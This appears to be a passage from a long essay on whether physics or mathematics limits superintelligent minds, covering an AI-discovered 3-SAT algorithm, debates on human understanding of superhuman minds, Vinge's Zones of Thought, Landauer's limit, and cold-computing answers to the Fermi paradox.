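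The real algorithms are much worse than that. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated that Anthropic's method becomes faster than the best older ones only when a formula has about 2<sup>2,200,000,000,000</sup> variables. His improvements reduced the exponent from 2.2 trillion to 8.6 billion. He also proved that no method in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could be faster than the older ones on general formulas with fewer than about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables. OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input that would fit in the memory of any computer.

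The refutation means we can no longer assume, as Finney did, that a search problem must take exponential time just because it looks hard. For 27 years, most experts were willing to build on the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, but it doesn't, and neither do some other well-known problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network, and Independent Set, which asks for a large set of points with no links between them.

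Much of his argument still holds, though. Lance Fortnow, a specialist in the theory of computing, explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm does not speed up Subset Sum or Traveling Salesman. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of n add up to a target, and its best algorithms still take about 2<sup>n/2</sup> steps. Traveling Salesman is the problem of finding the shortest round trip through n cities, and it still takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. A computer can translate both into 3-SAT, but the translation creates so many new variables that it cancels the speedup. Ten times as much computing still adds about 3.3 cities to the largest Traveling Salesman problem a computer can solve.

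Even 3-SAT may be nearly as hard as researchers believed before the new algorithms. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend returning to an older, weaker conjecture that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It is equivalent to saying that no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent from n to a fixed lower power, such as n<sup>0.99</sup>. The new algorithms don't do that, so the conjecture has not been refuted. Brunner and colleagues also show that many results that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis need only slight changes.

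The largest question, whether P equals NP, is also still open. If they are equal, every problem whose answers are easy to check has an algorithm whose running time grows like the cubic row of the table, though perhaps with a much higher exponent. Finney's explosion would then never happen in NP. If they differ, some problems in NP will always take more than polynomial time on their hardest cases, for a Power as well as a person. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow says he believes that settling the matter will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He also admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI would be finding proofs within five years, and says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

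Even if P and NP differ, Finney's argument has a weakness, because all of these results concern the hardest cases and the problems people care about are often much easier. Fortnow expects the new method will never beat the programs engineers already use for 3-SAT, which exploit whatever patterns a formula has. Apart from breaking codes, he has trouble thinking of practical tasks that still need P to equal NP. A mind could therefore reach Finney's limit on the Traveling Salesman problem and keep getting better at science, politics or war.

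The October result is also an example of the loop that Yudkowsky described, in which a machine uses its intelligence to find a more efficient method. The gain in efficiency is zero at any size a computer could handle, so r for this discovery is zero. One example is little evidence about other discoveries, but it shows that a mathematical breakthrough in efficiency need not make the machine that found it more capable.

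### What people can understand

Even if intelligence has no upper limit, or only a very high one, people might still be able to follow what superhuman minds think, given enough help and time. In 1996 Yudkowsky had thought they could not. He wrote in the "Zones of Thought" thread that no mortal can imagine someone smarter, so people should leave any problem that arises after the Singularity to the Powers.

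Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, disagreed. In Yudkowsky's paraphrase, Sullivan argued that a human brain is a general-purpose computer, so a person with enough pencil and paper could carry out by hand every step of any process that a computer can run, including a superintelligence. Finishing would take more than a billion lifetimes, but he considered that a limit on lifespan rather than on understanding. He concluded that a finite level of intelligence is enough to understand anything.

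Yudkowsky called this "flat wrong". His counterexample was a process so complicated that no machine with fewer than a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>) internal states could produce its output. He estimated that a brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, ten thousand times too few to represent the whole process. Someone with a pencil could still work through it one piece at a time without ever understanding what it was doing. Similarly, a dog could learn to push the tokens of a simple computer around without understanding the program. If Yudkowsky simulated another person's neurons by hand, he would probably never glimpse that person's thoughts.

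The examples show convincingly that someone can carry out a process without understanding it, but that is a point about the meaning of "understand" and doesn't make Sullivan's claim a mathematical error. Sullivan was right that a patient person with a pencil can carry out any computable process, though this is, as Yudkowsky rightly said, a poor sort of understanding, and it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted to know what a Power was planning.

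The quintillion-state process is also a very special case. People understand many things with far more parts than a brain has synapses, because they can ignore most of them. A litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but its temperature and pressure describe it well enough for most purposes. Yudkowsky's process has no exact summary, because he stipulated that nothing smaller could produce the same output. He doubted that even a real Singularity would involve anything so large. His more realistic worry was short programs with so many interacting properties that no person could keep track of them all, even if the whole program fitted on a page.

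Hanson thought that people could get around such limits by working together. Individuals may be able to handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that none of their members do. Sullivan made much the same point using Vinge's Zones. In September 1998 he wrote that the people of the High Beyond are not much cleverer than those below them, but the physics of their Zone allows better organization, so they can make things that nobody lower down can copy. He compared them to companies in rich countries, and said he had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Relying on a group's understanding works well for building aircraft, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to trust a superintelligence, who would have to take the group's word for it.

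The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis offers a small test. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts", but within days the computer scientist Ryan O'Donnell had written a simpler account for other researchers. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted a self-contained 18-page proof. They said the main ideas were their own and that ChatGPT had been invaluable in exploring them. After failing to find such a proof for 27 years, people needed about a month to understand and simplify one. This fits Yudkowsky's view that understanding is much easier than inventing. However, the model that found the algorithm is not a Power, and a proof is unusually easy to follow because every step has to be explicit.

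Yudkowsky had another reason for expecting confusion, which he called the simplicity barrier. When people imagine the future, they take the present and alter it. A superintelligence could rebuild everything from nothing, so anything that exists only by historical accident would disappear. He expected it to do away with evolution, the competition that shapes human society, and even everyday physics, which he considered wasteful. He complained that a basketball in flight uses septillions of tiny parts to compute one simple curve. A person might be able to understand the resulting world if it were explained, yet have no chance of predicting it.

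In July 1998, and again that September, Finney argued that people might predict a few simple things about posthumans, even if nearly everything in a posthuman's mind was beyond them. He started from the popular comparison between people facing posthumans and insects facing people. Insects probably don't understand anything, he said, so it is hardly fair to say that they fail to understand humans. But they do have a working model of the world, which can be judged by how well it copes with people. A butterfly flees from large animals, and its model is correct in that respect, because some people would like to catch it. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have lived off human beings for thousands of years without knowing anything about them.

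The analogy is less cheerful than Finney makes it sound. Insects evolved useful instincts over a very long time, as enormous numbers of insects with worse ones died, whereas people would be meeting a superintelligence for the first time. A butterfly's model also covers only the dangers its ancestors faced, so it works for a child with a net but not for a farmer who ploughs up the meadow.

Yudkowsky had come to a similar view on the narrow point. In *Singularity Analysis* he still maintained that humans could never understand the inner workings of a superintelligence, but he thought its behavior toward people might follow a few rules that anyone could understand. He was inclined to bet that it would, because the basic questions about humanity's fate seemed to have yes-or-no answers.

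## Could place limit minds in the real universe?

Vinge did not think so. In 2011 he told Gizmodo that the Zones rest on a "magical" assumption, and added, "I think in reality we're all in the Slow Zone."

Taken literally, the second remark would rule out the Singularity, because no true AI can exist in the Slow Zone. But in an interview from about the same time, quoted in *A Finite Future*, Vinge still expected a Singularity by 2030, barring catastrophe. The remarks are consistent if he meant only that the real universe has no Beyond, where physics is less restrictive and ships can travel faster than light. A superintelligence could then arise on Earth, but it would have no better place to go. Vinge had just said that the story wasn't about the real Singularity, which supports this reading.

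He also told Gizmodo that the novels make the Singularity a matter of space instead of time, with each Zone as a different stage. A traveller moving outward passes through, in order, the stages that a civilization staying at home would expect to reach over centuries. This is why he kept linking the Singularity to Fermi's paradox. If interstellar civilizations have already had their own Singularities, as he suggested to Blaschke, anyone looking for aliens is looking for superhuman minds.

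The Zones would explain the Fermi paradox by keeping superhuman minds away from Earth. A Power could not come here and remain a Power, and its ships and messages could not arrive faster than light. Earth's neighbours would be no cleverer than people, and in the novels such civilizations keep collapsing.

This explains the lack of visitors better than it explains the empty sky. Ordinary light presumably crosses the borders between Zones, so telescopes on Earth should detect very large engineering works in the Transcend, in this galaxy or another. The Slow Zone allows starships, and a culture whose ships reached almost a third of the speed of light, as Pham's old fleet did, could cross 100,000 light-years in well under half a million years. The collapses would therefore have to be very dependable. Vinge said he had no idea when McCauley asked him for the real answer.

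The lack of any sign of alien civilizations may not need a special explanation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) concludes that, once scientists treat their uncertainties properly, it is not at all unlikely that humanity is alone in the observable universe. It also points out that any other explanation has to hold for nearly every civilization. If 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves, we would still have to explain why we see no sign of the remaining 1 per cent.

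### What cold is worth

The closest thing to a better Zone in real physics is a cold place. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must raise entropy, a measure of how many states a system could be in, by a minimum amount elsewhere. Resetting a memory cell that might hold either 0 or 1 to 0 leaves it with one possible state instead of two, so its entropy falls. Under the second law of thermodynamics, entropy must rise by at least as much somewhere else, usually because the computer gives off heat.

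Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature of the surroundings above absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvin (K), roughly room temperature, that is about 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. At 2.7 K, the temperature of the faint background radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is about 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules, so the same energy can erase about 110 times as many bits. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) cites an experimental verification of the principle that Antoine Bérut and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2012.

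A computer has to be somewhere cold to save energy on erasing information. Refrigerating a chip reduces the energy each erasure takes, but pumping the heat out into warmer surroundings takes at least as much work as the chip saves.

The energy saving matters only to very efficient computers, since today's chips use thousands of times more energy than Landauer's minimum. It also applies only to erasing information. In principle, a computer can keep all its intermediate results, copy out the answer and then run backwards to where it started, erasing almost nothing. But it must still erase information when it corrects errors, because correction turns several possible wrong states into one right one.

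### Sandberg's giant computers

Transhumanists took up these limits early. Members of the Extropians' list had been discussing "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet, since the early 1990s, and some treated the physics lightly. After reading a news story in June 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Fractal Tardis Brains*, "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains." He proposed folding many such brains into little pockets that would together form a larger brain.

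Six months later, Sandberg (1999) worked out what known physics would allow in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*. Hanson announced the paper to the list on 28 December in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism* (1999). Sandberg cites Vinge's 1993 essay, but not the novel, and thanks the list's debaters for ideas. He considers limits on density, speed, size, energy and communication, and ends with three imaginary machines. The table's figures for erasures per joule follow from Landauer's formula.

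| Machine | What it is | Temperature | Erasures per joule | Erasures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | A diamond sphere with 1.8 times Earth's mass | 4 K | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Uranos | A swarm around a sunlike star, at Earth's distance from the Sun | 395 K | 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Chronos | A 100-kilometre sphere of ultra-dense quark matter | About 10<sup>9</sup> K | About 10<sup>14</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>53</sup> |

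Zeus gets about a hundred times as many erasures as Uranos out of each joule, but Uranos erases some 30 trillion times as many bits each second because it runs on a star's energy and can shed heat much faster. The heat a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, while the energy needed to erase a bit rises only in proportion to the temperature. Cooling a computer from 300 K to 30 K cuts the energy per erasure to a tenth, but the same surface can then support only a thousandth as many erasures per second. In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg concluded that processors "tend to be hot and small".

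A real mind that moved somewhere cold to save energy would do more thinking in total, but it would think more slowly unless it also built much larger radiators. In Vinge's galaxy, by contrast, machines farther out are both faster and smarter.

Sandberg found a second limit in the speed of light, because a large mind has to wait for messages from its parts. He compared the time a signal takes to cross a system with the time the system needs for one processing step. The two are about equal in a human brain, while a signal crossing Zeus takes about 40 billion steps. He estimated that a humanlike mind running at normal speed could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before the delays slowed it down. He thought larger minds might still hold together if their parts worked mostly on their own and slower, higher levels intervened when needed, much as in a brain. Signal delay therefore limits how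 large and fast a unified mind can be, but the limit is the same everywhere in the galaxy.

Sandberg left out limits that come from software, and conceded that they might prove more fundamental than the physical ones.

### Moving to the edge of the galaxy

Robert Bradbury, another contributor to the list, called planet-sized computers obsolete in *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), because an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power. Seven years later, he and the astronomer Milan Ćirković applied the physics of computing to the whole Milky Way.

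In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury argue that civilizations devoted to processing information will tend to move outward from the galactic centre. Starlight warms every solid object in interstellar space. There is more starlight toward the centre, so a computer there is warmer and uses more energy to erase each bit of information. The inner galaxy also has more exploding stars, which endanger computers as well as living things.

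They offer this as an answer to Fermi's paradox. The migrants would be compact and efficient, more like city-states than empires, and would see no point in broadcasting to planets like Earth. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, would hear nothing by listening to nearby stars, so Ćirković and Bradbury suggest looking for signs of engineering at the edges of other spiral galaxies instead.

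They cite *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which they date to 1991 and credit to "Vernon Vinge", for having placed advanced civilizations on the fringes of the Milky Way "though without the thermodynamical rationale". They call his arrangement "roughly analogous" to their own cold regions. The citation shows that they knew the novel, but not that they got the idea from it. Ćirković took fiction seriously enough to devote another paper, *Permanence*, to an answer to Fermi's paradox from Karl Schroeder's novel of that name.

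But the effect they describe is weak. By their estimate, efficiency in the outermost regions rises with the square root of the distance from the galactic centre, so a civilization that doubled its distance would get only 41 per cent more computing from its energy. It would also have much less material, because in their model ordinary matter thins out exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 10,000 light-years. Moving from 65,000 to 130,000 light-years from the centre would leave it with roughly an 800th as much matter around it.

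The total possible gain is also small, because the background radiation keeps everything at 2.7 K or above. Garrett calculates in *Slysh haloes* (2026) that an object in the galaxy's disk, far from any star, already settles at about 3.5 to 4 K. Leaving the galaxy would allow it only about 30 to 50 per cent more erasures per joule.

Garrett therefore looks for the saving near a civilization's own star. A simple dark object settles at about 278 K at Earth's distance from the Sun, 28 K at 100 times that distance, and 12 K at 550 times. A civilization could thus get most of the benefit of the cold without leaving its star. Garrett suggests that astronomers search for "Slysh haloes", thin swarms of cold computing machinery that would glow at wavelengths just under a millimetre. Existing surveys may already have recorded some.

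Cold machinery needs a very large surface to shed its heat. By Garrett's figures, a radiator needs about a thousandth of a square metre per watt at 300 K and 425 square metres per watt at 12 K. The astronomer Jason Wright argued in 2023 that this favours hot, compact computers, which do more computing for their mass. Garrett replies that a long-lived civilization might run short of energy before mass, and that very thin sheets would keep the mass down. Nobody knows which shortage would matter more to real aliens, and Garrett calls the migration argument "a suggestion rather than a theorem".

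If Wright is right about mass, the best place to think might even be the centre of the galaxy, where Vinge put the Unthinking Depths. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting where researchers imagined vast artificial minds around the supermassive black holes at the centres of galaxies. Matter falling into such a black hole can give off more power than any other steady source in the universe. Signals between the parts of such a mind would take days or even years, and this delay might matter more than the power supply in determining whether it was one mind or a loose federation.

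Time runs more slowly close to a black hole. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, calculate that people could safely orbit the one at the centre of the Milky Way closely enough that a year for them would be about a century for everyone else. To an outsider, they would seem to think about a hundred times more slowly, as if they had gone deeper into the Zones. But their thinking would seem normal to them, and they could solve any problem they could have solved at home.

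### Waiting for a colder universe

Ćirković later considered the cold of the far future instead of the cold at the galaxy's edge. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose that advanced civilizations are aestivating, or sleeping through a hot season. The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature near 2.7 × 10<sup>−30</sup> K, about 10<sup>30</sup> times colder than now. By Landauer's formula, a joule saved until then could erase 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it could today. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible would secure its supplies and sleep until then, and astronomers would see very little of it.

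The hypothesis requires civilizations that matured long before ours, spread widely, agreed on a plan, could defend what they held and were almost undetectable while they slept. Sandberg and colleagues admit that a single unusual civilization could spoil the explanation, so they suggest that the sleepers might prevent others from misbehaving.

The multiplier of 10<sup>30</sup> is a theoretical maximum. At the final temperature, a machine the size of a cluster of galaxies would need about 10<sup>17</sup> years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. The paper suggests that a sensible time to start might be in about 270 billion years, when the universe has cooled to 10<sup>−8</sup> K, because further cooling would do little more to prevent errors. By the same formula, the multiplier would then be about 270 million.

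Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that no civilization in the present universe would get even this gain. They point out that Sandberg and colleagues assume a computer must dump its entropy into the background radiation, when today's universe contains many other things that could absorb it. Charles Bennett had helped found the theory of reversible computing, and Robin Hanson had long debated superintelligence.

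Suppose a civilization has a hot tank and a cold tank. An engine running between them can provide the energy to erase bits and push the resulting entropy into the cold tank until the two tanks reach the same temperature. The total number of bits it can erase depends on how far the tanks were from that state at the start, not on the temperature of the sky, so the total is the same whether the civilization begins today or in a trillion years.

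Waiting is worthwhile only when a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. Until then it has good reason to act, because stars and other natural processes are wasting what it could use. A galaxy full of such civilizations should show visible activity, so aestivation does not explain why the sky looks empty.

This is a convincing reply to the case for waiting. It also weakens the case for moving to cold places, which it does not discuss, because a civilization with its own hot and cold stores need not depend much on its surroundings. But a computer that runs on starlight constantly takes in new energy and has to radiate heat, so the temperature of its radiators still affects how much it can do.

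Recent papers have not made aestivation more plausible. Garrett mentions the objection and adds that even a sleeping civilization would need some machinery running now, to keep watch and make repairs. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues more simply, against all such answers to Fermi's paradox, that a civilization could do most of its computing in the most efficient place and still send probes that need few resources to nearby stars.

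### More computing, but the same thoughts

Temperature changes the minimum energy a mind needs to erase information, but it doesn't limit what kind of mind can exist in a place, as the Zones do. At Landauer's minimum, a superintelligence that had to erase 10<sup>20</sup> bits a second would need 0.0026 watts at 2.7 K and 0.29 watts at 300 K. If it could run at the edge of the galaxy, it could run the same program on Earth with a slightly larger power supply and reach the same conclusions. In the novel, no amount of power would let it run in the Slow Zone.

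A large enough difference in the amount of computing could still make some thoughts impossible. A civilization with a fixed store of energy might finish a calculation at a low temperature that it could never finish at a higher one. But if a lock with on-off switches can be opened only by trial and error, 110 times as much computing would be enough for fewer than seven extra switches. Even the full 10<sup>30</sup>-fold gain from aestivation would add only about a hundred.

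Sandberg notes that ordinary molecular matter melts above about 3,600 K, so no computer made of it could work inside a star. But a brain would fail at a far lower temperature, so anywhere cool enough for a brain is also cool enough for a computer. A real Slow Zone would have to be a region where human brains work normally and no machine can match them, and the physics of heat and signals gives no reason to expect one.
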